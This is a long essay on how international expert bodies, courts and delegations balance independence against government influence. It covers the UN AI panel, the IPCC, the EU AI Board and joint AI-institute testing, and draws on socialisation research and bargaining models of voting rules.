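As a UN "expert on mission", each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were also independent of the UN (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

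The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It had to publish by July. The members ranked the subjects they wanted to work on and formed seven working groups, covering subjects such as AI science, economics and human rights. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text.

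In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had refused, because the members had worked through their differences by negotiating.

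A panel member who objects to the text can dissent in public but cannot block it until changes are made, as a delegate in a consensus body can. A government therefore could not protect itself from an unwelcome finding by persuading only one member.

The members described the report as a "broad consensus" and stated that nobody was expected to endorse every point. According to Ressa, they found agreement across national lines "remarkably easy" on most issues, but the need to agree pushed the text towards the centre. She told governments to treat the findings as "the floor of our concern".

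These accounts come from the co-chairs, who have an interest in presenting the panel as united. The drafts could show whether members softened passages awkward for their home countries, but outsiders have not seen them. The final text offers only weak evidence of independence. In the executive summary, the panel attributes 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China. It also warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", but does not name a government that might do this. Members could agree on that warning more easily than on a list of countries.

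Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel should have shown its disagreements. They wanted to know what counted as consensus and how members had chosen the topics, since the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. If they are right, experts who resist their governments may still be biased towards the subjects on which they have built their careers.

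Governments have openly tried to influence the panel. At the June briefing, the EU proposed subjects for shorter reports, India asked the panel not to concentrate only on risks, and China wanted practical recommendations. Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations, because that would quickly politicise it. Ressa distinguished governments' "interest" in the panel, which she thought healthy, from interference. She mentioned possible reports on the environment and child safety, both of which were on the EU's list. Almost any group of AI experts might choose those subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence of EU influence.

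UN staff could also have influenced the panel. Oweke recalls that governments did not want to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own role in AI policy. The head of that office still coordinates the secretariat, though staff from other UN agencies also take part. Three people who helped edit and draft the text reported to the panel on its substance and to United Nations University on administrative matters. The panel does not need the UN's approval for its findings.

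### When governments advise, approve or vote

Other expert bodies give governments different powers over the text.

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The experts whom governments nominate to it only advise the writers. Bengio confirmed to TIME magazine in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had backed the previous one. More than 30 countries and international organisations did support it, including Britain, China and the EU, and the United States could not prevent its publication.

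The two AI reports are not fully independent of each other. Ressa said that the UN panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of AI's capabilities and risks. If the safety report had left something out because of governments' advisers, the UN panel might have missed it too.

Governments have much more say over IPCC reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments selects them. The authors write the long chapters as independent scientists. Government delegations, acting on instructions, then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors attend these sessions and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters.

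At the approval session in Berlin in April 2014, delegations had graphs removed from the summary. The graphs, which the authors had prepared, grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. Emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Some developing countries objected, fearing that negotiators would use the categories to divide up obligations in the next climate agreement. David Victor, one of the lead authors, and two colleagues described the episode that year in the journal *Science*.

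The delegations did not change the data, and the grouping by income remained in the longer technical summary. But ministers and journalists are more likely to read the short summary, so the deletion mattered. Line-by-line approval does make it harder for governments to disown a summary later. But the procedure is slow, and an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, while the AI panel has to report annually.

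In the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), experts draft standards in a personal capacity before the national bodies vote on them. The ISO/IEC directives recommend that these experts keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them. In the working group, an expert can still support a definition that the national body later votes against.

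| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members are unpaid; the UN and voluntary donors cover support | Panel members |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the choice of writers; governments nominate advisers | Britain funds the secretariat | Chair and writers |
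| IPCC | Governments and observers nominate; the bureau selects | Authors are unpaid; governments fund the secretariat | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary |
| ISO/IEC working groups on AI | National standards bodies and liaison organisations | Usually the experts' employers | Experts draft; national bodies vote |

Appointment in a personal capacity matters most in the first two bodies, where no government has to approve the final text. A government that wants to influence them has to act earlier, through nominations, funding or persuasion. In ISO/IEC work, a government can wait for the vote, although the national standards body that casts it may be a private organisation with its own members to satisfy.

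### What the votes of international judges show

The UN panel does not publish how its members vote on disputed passages, if they vote at all. The International Court of Justice publishes the votes of its 15 judges, who can stand for re-election. Judges may sit in cases involving their own country, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo recorded which party each judge had supported in disputes between states since the court began work in 1946. They compared judges from the states involved with other judges, and tested whether judges favoured states that resembled their own in wealth, political system, language or religion.

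Judges voted for their home state about 90 per cent of the time, compared with a necessary average of 50 per cent across both parties to a dispute, because a vote against one is a vote for the other. When their own state was not involved, judges tended to favour countries about as wealthy as their own. Posner and de Figueiredo found weaker evidence that judges favoured states with a similar political system or culture, and little or no evidence that they favoured their state's military allies.

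The gap is large, but the court had decided only dozens of cases, so the home-state figure rests on a small number of votes. It is also an average, and individual judges can differ from it. In 2004 the American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, joined the majority in ruling that the United States had failed to tell arrested Mexicans of their right to contact their consulate.

The 90 per cent figure could have several explanations other than government instructions. One is selection, since a state will probably support a lawyer whose views it already knows and likes, and a state that appoints a judge for a single case can choose someone sympathetic to its argument. Another is shared legal culture, as a judge who trained in the same tradition as the state's lawyers may find their reasoning more natural. The results on wealth fit shared legal culture better than direct orders, because the judge's home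 state was not a party to those cases. But rich states may also share interests, and the voting figures are consistent with either shared interests or a shared outlook.

Reappointment is a third possibility, and the European Court of Human Rights is a better place to test it. Each member state has one judge on the court, who normally takes part in important cases against that state. Erik Voeten, in "The Impartiality of International Judges" (2008), studied the court's dissents and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government. He found no systematic bias along cultural or geopolitical lines. Judges differed more in how willing they were to defer to governments in general, and those from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments.

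A reform in 2010 then replaced the European judges' renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term. In "(Non)renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights" (2022), Øyvind Stiansen found that judges favoured their home governments less once they could no longer seek another term. This is stronger evidence than the comparison at the International Court of Justice, because the rule changed while the court and its work stayed largely the same. It does not rule out an effect from selection, since governments still nominated the candidates.

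These findings may apply less strongly to AI experts. A judge has to decide whether a particular state broke the law, and that state may lose territory or money. The UN panel reviews research and rarely has to rule for or against a country, so its members should have less reason to defend their governments. They may feel more pressure to do so when they write about export controls on chips, freely downloadable AI models or state surveillance, where a general finding can look like a judgement on one or two countries.

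Experts may agree with their governments more because they share an outlook than out of loyalty. Ressa told the Assembly that members from what she called the global majority had a strong voice in looking for AI's opportunities, and developing countries' diplomats asked for much the same emphasis at the briefing. The members may simply have seen the same needs at home. If so, their agreement with their governments reflects the knowledge that the Assembly wanted when it asked for geographical balance.

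### Experts with government jobs on UN human rights committees

The committees that monitor UN human rights treaties resemble the AI panel more closely than a court does. Their members serve in a personal capacity, but each treaty's member states nominate and elect them, and most committees allow re-election. In *The UN Human Rights Treaty System* (2001), Anne Bayefsky calculated that about half of the people who had served on the committees since they began had worked for their governments in some capacity.

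That number describes members' careers, not how they act on the committees. A former ambassador may defend governments out of habit, or may know which official answers are evasive. Researchers cannot repeat Posner and de Figueiredo's main test here, because committee members normally step aside when their committee examines their own country. The committees also make many decisions by consensus, so there are few individual votes to compare.

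The chairs of the committees tried to deal with government ties in 2012 by endorsing guidelines in Addis Ababa. Under these guidelines, a political affiliation with the executive branch of a state is a threat to a member's independence, and members are to stay out of the examination of their own country. By that standard, a minister or serving ambassador would be a poor choice, but a professor at a state university could serve. Ukraine's complaint about a manager at a state-owned bank would be harder to settle.

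The UN's AI panel relies mainly on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues called on it to set up a standing conflicts committee, with rules on when members should step aside. Such rules would be harder to write than those of the human rights committees, which examine one country at a time. A chapter on computing power concerns the United States and China throughout, and the panel would lose four members if everyone from those two countries had to step aside.

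## Do government delegates come to act for the body they sit on?

Experts with a personal mandate may lean towards their own governments, while instructed delegates can drift towards the body where they spend their working week. Dietrich von Kyaw, Germany's ambassador to the EU in the 1990s, joked that people back home called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative), as Lewis (2005) recounts in *The Janus Face of Brussels*.

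*Socialisation* is the process by which newcomers learn a community's norms and rules and come to follow them. Nearly all the evidence on whether this happens to government delegates comes from the EU and arms control, and most of it predates the AI bodies by two decades.

### Three reasons to side with the group

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguished three mechanisms that could make a delegate act on a body's norms. The delegate in the incident-register talks, for example, has a government that wants to give companies 15 days to report a death, while the other delegations want 10. Under *strategic calculation*, the delegate supports 10 days because the others may return the favour. Under *role playing*, the delegate has learned that members of this group do not hold out alone over a detail, and accepts 10 days without weighing the benefits.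 Under *normative suasion*, the others have convinced the delegate that 10 days is right.

The delegate would say the same thing in the meeting in all three cases. Researchers therefore need to see what happens when circumstances change.

| Mechanism | If the others can no longer return favours | After the delegate returns to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | Goes back to 15 days | Argues for 15 days |
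| Role playing | Still accepts 10 days | Probably argues for 15 days, like colleagues there |
| Normative suasion | Still accepts 10 days | Still argues for 10 days |

Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, proposed changing incentives as the test for distinguishing self-interest from socialisation. The distinction also matters to governments, because a ministry can correct a self-interested delegate by changing the rewards but may have to replace one whose views have changed.

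### The EU ambassadors' committee

Some of the best evidence for a change of belief comes from the Committee of Permanent Representatives, where the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies prepare ministers' meetings. Lewis conducted 118 interviews with participants between 1996 and 2003. The committee meets every week, and its members serve about five years on average. National experts from the capitals are not allowed in the room. The ambassadors often discuss the hardest problems over lunch, without interpreters or note-takers.

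Ambassadors also help each other get better instructions. An ambassador with an impossible order may ask the others to object fiercely, then report to the capital that the position has no support. One told Lewis that ambassadors had to show the capital they had "a black eye". A ministry that relies on such reports may overestimate how firmly other governments oppose its position.

Lewis's main case is a 1994 directive that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections in the member state where they lived. Adopting it required unanimity, and six governments claimed serious difficulties at home. France wanted to cap the council seats open to citizens of other member states in places where they made up more than a fifth of voters. Several delegations objected that this violated equal treatment. The French ambassador maintained the demand, as instructed, until a lunch on 7 December. He then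 dropped it and persuaded his foreign minister to accept the directive.

He also had to defend an exemption for Belgium, which feared that the new voters would upset the balance between language communities in some municipalities. According to Lewis, the French ambassador doubted the Belgian case at first but came to believe in it. Denmark dropped its demand for a minimum residence period. Portugal's ambassador had instructions to reject any exemption, but agreed with his minister to abstain.

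Lewis had set out in advance four kinds of behaviour that ordinary bargaining could not easily explain: delegates restraining their demands without expecting a reward, following informal rules without fear of punishment, helping others for nothing in return, and dropping unconvincing arguments even though they had a veto. He found examples of all four, and no delegation threatened a veto. He classed most of the concessions as role playing and the French ambassador's conduct as normative suasion.

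The case is less clear than Lewis suggests. France had already won an exemption for local offices that help to choose its senators, so giving up the cap could have been part of a trade. Many ambassadors also had instructions to keep the subject away from ministers, who might have turned it into a public quarrel, so settling it quietly served their governments as well as the committee. The participants also described their motives to Lewis more than a year later.

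### Surveys of officials in Brussels

Surveys cover more people and attribute more influence to the home country. Beyers's *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* studies officials in the Council's working groups, who negotiate drafts before the ambassadors see them. One sample had 123 full-time officials from several member states. A second, partly overlapping sample had 95 Belgians, many of whom attended only part-time. Each official rated, from 1 to 6, nine statements about how to behave in the group. Five described working towards a common European policy, and four described balancing or defending national positions.

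Beyers found no consistent link between how long officials had spent in the groups and how strongly they agreed with the European statements. If contact changed people, more time should have meant stronger agreement. Officials from countries with pro-European elites took a more European view of their job, as did Belgians who thought poorly of their own government's coordination. One Belgian described the standing instruction as, roughly, to do what seemed appropriate, improve European decisions and make no enemies. Such an official may seem to have adopted the group's views when the ministry has simply given little direction.

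More surprisingly, among Belgian officials who spent less than half their time in Council groups, those who endorsed one set of statements tended to endorse the other (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). Officials who were more involved were less likely to combine the two roles. But Beyers asked officials how they should act, and they may behave differently in meetings.

Hooghe surveyed 105 senior European Commission officials in 1996 and 93 in 2002. These officials are not government delegates and are barred from taking instructions from any government, so if an international body can change anyone's loyalties, it should be able to change theirs. The surveys measured on a seven-point scale how far they thought EU institutions, rather than member states, should govern the EU. Each extra year of service was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points, which was statistically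 indistinguishable from zero.

The 78 officials who had joined before the age of 30 moved faster, at 0.077 points a year, or one point in 13 years. Across the whole sample, growing up in a federal country such as Germany or Belgium was the best predictor of support for EU authority. Years in a national administration reduced that support. Government delegates usually arrive from one in mid-career, so Hooghe's results suggest that few will change their beliefs.

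Even the effect on younger recruits may be smaller than it looks, because Hooghe compared people with different lengths of service rather than following the same people over time. More than half of those she interviewed in 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001. Officials who disliked its aims may have left sooner, which would make long service appear to increase support.

Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, found little evidence in the growing research that officials were "going native" in EU institutions. That is compatible with much of what Lewis observed, since delegates can adopt a committee's manners without giving up their government's aims.

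### Chinese arms-control diplomats

Findings from the EU may not apply elsewhere, because it is an unusually close union. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) examined Chinese diplomats in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, using interviews and changes in official language.

One of Johnston's cases is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 but has not ratified. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban would make it harder for China to catch up in warhead design. Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to explain the signature, and argued that China's leaders did not want other states to blame them for wrecking the treaty. That motive is closer to strategic calculation than to a change of belief, although the reward was a good reputation.

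He found stronger signs of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asia-Pacific states that began in 1994. Chinese officials arrived suspicious of multilateral security talks. By the late 1990s, some of the officials who handled the forum were defending them in Beijing. But the talks also suited China's interests, because they offered an alternative to American military alliances in Asia. Interviews can hardly show whether the officials had come to believe in the talks or were pursuing those interests, since both would lead to the same policy.

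### Did the work change them, or did they arrive that way?

The main objection to socialisation research is self-selection. People who like an institution may seek jobs there, and those who choose staff or delegates may prefer candidates who already share its aims. In Hooghe's data, an average of 65 per cent of senior Commission officials wanted decisions on 13 policies taken at the European level, compared with 56 per cent of national elites and 53 per cent of the public. Self-selection may explain some of that difference, though an observer could easily attribute all of it to working at the Commission.

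Hooghe also asked officials why they had joined. About a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, and 39 per cent mentioned building a career. Self-selection by idealists therefore explains only part of the difference. The officials' national backgrounds, which also predate the job, explain more of it.

Who serves as a delegate depends more on the government's choice than on the delegate's own. A government may send an enthusiast to a body it supports and a hard bargainer to one it distrusts. Selection can therefore make it look as if serving on a body changed a delegate when it didn't, or hide a change that did happen. Beyers suspected that Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the European Community in 1973 with doubts about supranational rule, had picked officials who shared those doubts.

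Lewis tried to deal with the problem by interviewing newcomers, including some from new member states, and by interviewing some people again later. One deputy ambassador remembered seeing colleagues as opponents at first. This is evidence of learning, but it depends on memory, and Lewis had no comparison group of similar diplomats who stayed at home.

Self-selection is less of a problem for Beyers's conclusion. In the Belgian sample, 72 per cent of part-timers said they had come to European work for reasons such as chance or availability, compared with 50 per cent of full-timers. More of the full-timers had sought the work or won it on merit, so self-selection should have made them look more European than the part-timers. They did not, which makes a strong effect of contact even less likely.

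In Johnston's case, the Chinese foreign ministry was wary of the regional forum when it joined, so it had little reason to send officials who already believed in it. The ministry could still have kept the officials who proved good at the work and moved the sceptics elsewhere. Together, these studies support the claim that long service changes how delegates negotiate, but give much weaker support to the claim that it changes what they want.

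### Negotiating under the eyes of a constituent

Even a delegate who agrees with the group has to answer to someone at home. Psychologists have simulated this in the laboratory by having volunteers negotiate on behalf of a constituent. In "Looking Tough" (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton varied whether the constituent watched. Both negotiators could gain by trading items they valued differently, much as one government might accept a shorter reporting deadline in return for an exemption for military systems. Pairs who were watched put more pressure on each other and reached agreements that were worse for the two sides combined.

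Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found an exception in "Accountability to Constituents" (1984). They varied how accountable negotiators were and whether the negotiators expected to cooperate with each other afterwards. Accountability reduced joint gains when negotiators expected no further cooperation, but increased them when they did. Negotiators who must justify the result are reluctant to give things away, and those who will need the other side later are reluctant to threaten it, so negotiators under both pressures have to look for a trade that satisfies both sides.

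Daniel Druckman's meta-analysis, "Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation" (1994), combined the results of many such experiments. Accountability to a constituent affected compromise less than several other conditions did, such as time pressure and whether negotiators saw the task as a contest. However, compromise differs from joint gain, since two governments that split every difference may both do worse than if each insisted on the point it cared about most.

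These experiments suggest that privacy helps most when delegates will not meet again. One ambassador told Lewis that he sometimes presented an unrealistic argument from his finance minister and dropped it if nobody supported it. In front of cameras, he might have had to keep defending it. Lewis cites a model by the political scientist David Stasavage in which public bargaining encourages negotiators to take unyielding positions to impress people at home. This temptation should be strong at an AI summit, where ministers appear briefly before the press, and weaker in a working group whose members expect years of further meetings.

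Checkel (2002), in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, also examined how persuasion depends on the audience, the size of the group, how politicised the setting is and whether participants are new to it. Closed meetings make it harder for a parliament to discover that a delegate has conceded more than the government intended. A body could reduce this problem by bargaining in private and then publishing the drafts and each government's final position. The laboratory evidence is only a rough guide to such choices, since the volunteers negotiated for minutes over small stakes and did not represent a ministry.

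### The EU AI Board

Representatives on the EU AI Board have to both represent a government and apply a common law. Member states designate them under Article 65 of the AI Act for a three-year term, renewable once. Each representative must have relevant competences and powers at home, act as the country's single contact point for the board and be able to coordinate the national authorities that apply the Act. One of the representatives chairs the board. The Commission's AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is an observer.

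The Act does not specify whether representatives must follow instructions. It requires the board to keep its activities objective and impartial, but it also requires its members to have authority inside their own administrations. A representative who urges ministry colleagues to adopt the board's view could therefore be doing what Article 65 requires. Lewis treated this behaviour as a sign of socialisation in an ambassador, but it would be much weaker evidence of socialisation for a board representative.

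Article 66 tasks the board with advising and assisting the Commission and the member states. It can share technical expertise, help national authorities apply the Act in similar ways, and issue recommendations and written opinions. The Act leaves the election of the chair and the voting arrangements to the board's rules of procedure. Adopting those rules was on the agenda of the board's first formal meeting, in September 2024.

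The board's work on general-purpose AI shows how hard it is to infer motives from a common position. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Under the Act, the AI Office and the board assess whether such a code is adequate, and on 1 August the Commission and the board announced that this one was.

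The duties for providers took effect the next day. A representative with doubts therefore had to weigh the code against the alternative, in which companies would have legal duties but no recognised code for meeting them. That representative could have agreed because the text was good, because the group expected it or because the alternative was worse. Agreement in August 2025 is consistent with all three of Checkel's mechanisms, and also with an instruction from home to accept.

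The board is less conducive to socialisation than the ambassadors' committee. The full board meets only a few times a year, and its members do most of their work in their own capitals, so they resemble Beyers's part-timers more than Lewis's ambassadors. Officials who also attend the board's subgroups have more contact, but Beyers's results give little reason to expect that contact alone will change their loyalties.

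Delegates seem more likely to start taking instructions from a different part of their government than to start acting for the body they sit on. Trondal (2000), in *Multiple Institutional Embeddedness in Europe*, used 160 questionnaires and 47 interviews with Danish, Norwegian and Swedish officials. He argued that foreign ministries have a weaker coordinating role in the Commission's expert committees than in Council working groups. The AI Board resembles an expert committee because it advises the Commission, which also provides its secretariat. Its members may therefore take their lead from a digital ministry or a regulator. A member who departs from the foreign ministry's view could still be following instructions.

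### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Staff at the national AI institutes have worked together more closely than most diplomats do, because they had to run the same experiments. Before the network's first meeting in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable language model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results.

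Institutes from more countries then joined a test led by Singapore, which covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They checked whether two models' safeguards worked in languages other than English, and compared automatic grading with human reviewers' judgement. A third exercise, in 2025, dealt with *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

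In these exercises, participants had to agree on how to translate a prompt, how many attempts to give a model and what counted as a harmful answer. They could settle most of these questions by looking at the results. An evaluator who abandons a national method because it gives unreliable scores has been persuaded on a technical question, but this need not weaken the evaluator's commitment to the government's aims.

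It is unclear whether the staff worked under instructions. Their institutes must have approved their participation and the use of national resources. The American institute's later orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation could limit what its staff endorse. But no government has published instructions on which results its evaluators should accept, and scientists may not have needed any while the exercises were voluntary and created no duties for companies. A harder test would come if a joint method showed that a leading model from one institute's own country was unsafe and the other institutes wanted to publish the result.

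### How to study socialisation in an AI body

No published study appears to have measured socialisation among delegates to an international AI body. Claims that these delegates have developed a common loyalty, or that they still simply relay their governments' positions, therefore rest on analogy and anecdote.

Beyers described the study design that would come closest to answering this question. Researchers would interview officials before they join a body, while they serve and after they leave. The last interview could show whether officials still held the views they had expressed on the body or had only been playing a role in meetings. The study would also need to include similar officials who did not join, since opinions on AI are changing quickly everywhere. Without that comparison, a researcher might credit the AI Board with a shift that a serious accident or a new model had caused in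 every ministry.

Interviews alone would still not show whether officials act as they say they do. Researchers would also need confidential access to delegates' instructions and the reports they send home. They could then count how often a delegate asked for a change to the instructions, and check whether the change favoured the group's position and whether the delegate kept arguing for it when the government had nothing to gain. Ministries may refuse such access for years, particularly on military AI.

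The samples would also be small. The AI Board has 27 national representatives and the network of institutes has ten members, so a few unusual people could skew an average. Including subgroups and technical staff would help. The board is a convenient place to start because representatives who took their seats in September 2024 will complete their first three-year terms in 2027. Researchers could interview those who leave and those who replace them, if they reach the newcomers before their first meeting.

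## How do voting rules change whom governments send and what delegates do?

A government that fears its delegate will side with the group can send somebody harder to persuade. It may even gain by sending somebody who likes the proposed agreement less than the government does, because the other side then has to offer more. Economists use the term *strategic delegation* for choosing a representative with different preferences from one's own to get a better result. Whether this helps the government depends largely on how many votes the body needs to make a decision.

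Work on bargaining since Schelling implied that governments should send reluctant delegates, who can hold out for more, while work on legislatures implied that voters should choose enthusiasts, who are more likely to end up in the winning coalition. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, combined both motives in one model and found that a higher majority requirement leads to more reluctant delegates. An open 2008 draft of the article has the same main result and sets out the full model.

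### Two states that must both agree

Suppose a common rule on testing AI models is worth 6 to state A and 10 to state B, and both must agree to it. The states can make *side payments*, transfers that compensate a state for its consent, such as B paying for a testing laboratory in A. The delegates split equally whatever surplus they see. If both delegates value the rule as their governments do, they see a surplus of 16, so B pays A 2 and each state ends with 8.

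Now A sends a delegate who values the rule at only 2. The delegates see a total value of 12 and split it evenly, so B pays A 4. A's delegate counts this as 2 plus 4, or 6. But the rule is really worth 6 to state A, so A ends with 10 and B with 6.

| Delegates sent | Value to A's delegate | Value to B's delegate | B pays A | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faithful | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
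| A's reluctant | 2 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Both reluctant | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both hostile | −1 | −1 | No rule | 0 | 0 |

B can restore the original division by sending an equally reluctant delegate. But each government would still gain by sending a slightly more reluctant one, since every extra point of reluctance brings its state half a point. If both end up with delegates who value the rule below zero, the delegates see no gain to share and reject a rule worth 16.

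Governments have reasons to stop before that point. When only a few states take part, each knows that its own delegate could block a rule it wants. Harstad adds that a skewed choice of delegate does more harm if the delegate also has duties at home. A minister who is hostile to testing will resist it in domestic policy too, and the harm grows with the number of domestic decisions the minister makes. By this reasoning, governments should lose less by sending a hardliner to a technical working group than to a summit of ministers.

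A government can get the same effect without replacing its delegate. It can instruct a willing diplomat to refuse, or leave the final decision to somebody more reluctant. Harstad cites work by Hans Haller and Steinar Holden on groups that require a supermajority at home to ratify a deal, which gives the decision to a voter more sceptical than the average. He predicts that such requirements will be more common among members of international bodies that also need large majorities to make decisions.

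### Three states and two votes

Reluctance can hurt a state once the others can adopt a rule without it. Suppose there is a third state, C, to which the rule is worth 4, and any two of the three states can adopt it. The majority can also charge the outvoted state 2, perhaps as a compulsory fee for the testing scheme. B makes the proposal and needs one partner.

If all the delegates are faithful, B chooses A. Together they have 18 (6 plus 10, plus C's fee of 2), or 9 each. C gets a rule worth 4 and pays the fee of 2, so it ends with 2.

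Now A again sends the delegate who values the rule at 2. A coalition with A would give B only 7, because A's delegate demands so much compensation. A coalition with C would give B 8, so B chooses C. A is outvoted, pays the fee and receives no compensation. A ends with 4, whereas a faithful delegate would have brought it 9.

C could also have done better by sending a delegate who was keener on the rule than C itself was. If A's delegate were faithful, a delegate from C who valued the rule at 7 would be the easier partner to win over, and C would end with 6.5 instead of 2. A would then have reason to send someone keener still. Majority voting can therefore lead governments to compete in the opposite direction, by sending delegates who accept rules that are too burdensome for their countries.

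In Harstad's model the proposer keeps a larger share than its partners but chooses them in the same way. A laboratory experiment by Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg, published in 2018, supports this part of the theory, since proposers tended to leave out participants who needed a larger share to vote yes.

A government gains less from sending an enthusiastic delegate if coalitions form for reasons other than support for the proposal. A state in a stable bloc will be in or out of the majority whatever its delegate thinks of one proposal, so it may as well send a tough bargainer. Harstad concludes that a body with stable coalitions should require a smaller majority, to offset such delegates' reluctance. That could matter in UN bodies where the EU and the Group of 77 negotiate as blocs.

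### How large should the majority be?

If governments sent only faithful delegates, unanimity would be best in Harstad's model, because the states that gain would have to compensate any that lose. A smaller majority can ignore the losers. It might adopt a rule worth 5 each to B and C that costs A 14, leaving the three states 4 worse off in total. But unanimity also encourages governments to send reluctant delegates, who reject rules worth having. Harstad's best threshold is the one at which these two errors cancel out:

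2*T*(1 + *δ*/*m* − *δ*) − *hm* = *V*(1 − *δ*)

Here *m* is the share of votes required, *T* is the most that a majority can take from an outvoted state, *h* measures how widely the rule's value varies between states, and *V* is the rule's highest possible average value. The last term, *δ*, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the talks go to another round, so a low *δ* gives the proposer more power.

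If *h* is 2, *δ* is 0.5 and *V* is 4, the best threshold is half the votes when a majority can take 1 from each outvoted state, and three-quarters when it can take 1.5. A body that can impose large losses on a minority should therefore require more votes than one that can impose only small losses. Even at the best threshold, governments send delegates who are slightly more reluctant than the governments themselves.

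Nobody could calculate such a threshold for a real AI body, since the inputs are unknown. The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes a very large number of states, but the network of AI institutes has ten members. It assumes that other delegations can see a delegate's preferences, so a secret instruction would not help. It also assumes that states can make side payments. A government can accept money for the cost of testing, but may refuse any sum for letting foreign inspectors into a military laboratory. Harstad notes that without transfers a state would gain nothing from a skewed delegate, and that if states had similar expectations of the rule, a simple majority would be best.

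Harstad cites the EU as evidence. Observers often regard the Council, which needs a qualified majority or unanimity, as more inclined to keep existing policy than the Commission and the European Parliament, which decide by simple majority. The comparison fits the theory but does not test it well, because the Commission and the Parliament could both favour more EU legislation for reasons unrelated to their voting rules. Commissioners may not take instructions from governments, and voters elect members of the Parliament directly.

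### Demands fixed before the talks

An instruction can also work as a minimum demand that the delegate cannot lower during the meeting. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) modelled negotiations in which every participant makes such a demand, and found that requiring unanimity can lead to wasteful delay. In their 2024 working paper on the same model, they found that no other voting rule has this effect, not even one that requires all members but one to agree.

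In the model, governments bargain over how to divide a fixed gain, for as many rounds as they need. Before each round, every government announces the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds its delegate with a certain probability and otherwise collapses, for example because new evidence undermines the reason given for it. One government, chosen at random, then makes a proposal. If the proposal fails, the governments set new demands and try again, but they value a later deal less.

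Suppose three governments must all agree on how to divide a gain of 9. If each demands 3, they can settle at once. But each can see that if another government's demand collapses, the proposer will take the extra. A government that had demanded more could have claimed it instead. The risk of demanding more is that both of the other demands hold and the talks fail for that round.

Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how likely demands are to hold. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, immediate agreement among three governments is stable only if each demand holds at least 63 per cent of the time. Their formula gives a minimum of 92 per cent for ten governments and 97 per cent for 27, because at least one demand is more likely to collapse in a larger group. Below the minimum, the model makes some delay unavoidable.

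Delay is still possible above the minimum. All three governments may make the largest demand they can and wait for the others to give way. They then reach a deal only when at least two of the three demands collapse in the same round. If each demand holds 80 per cent of the time, the chance of a deal is about 10 per cent a round, so a deal would take about ten rounds on average.

If two of the three votes are enough, the proposer leaves out whichever of the other governments demands more. Those two therefore undercut each other until neither demands more than it could expect from waiting. A deal passes in the first round, with the proposer taking more than two-thirds of the gain and the excluded government getting nothing.

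*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version, contrasts unanimity and majority voting in the same way, except that a government's demand lapses when it becomes the proposer. It also cites research by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, who found that an alliance sends a more aggressive delegate into two-sided talks when it chooses the delegate by unanimity. A bloc that settles its position by consensus may therefore enter talks with a harder line than most of its members wanted.

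More frequent meetings may help, because demands are less likely to collapse before the next proposal when the gap between rounds is shorter. Immediate agreement then becomes stable again, though long delay also remains possible. The EU ambassadors' weekly meetings come closer to this condition than annual AI summits. However, Miettinen and Vanberg assume that governments can reset their demands before every round, which a delegate whose instructions need clearance from five ministries cannot always do.

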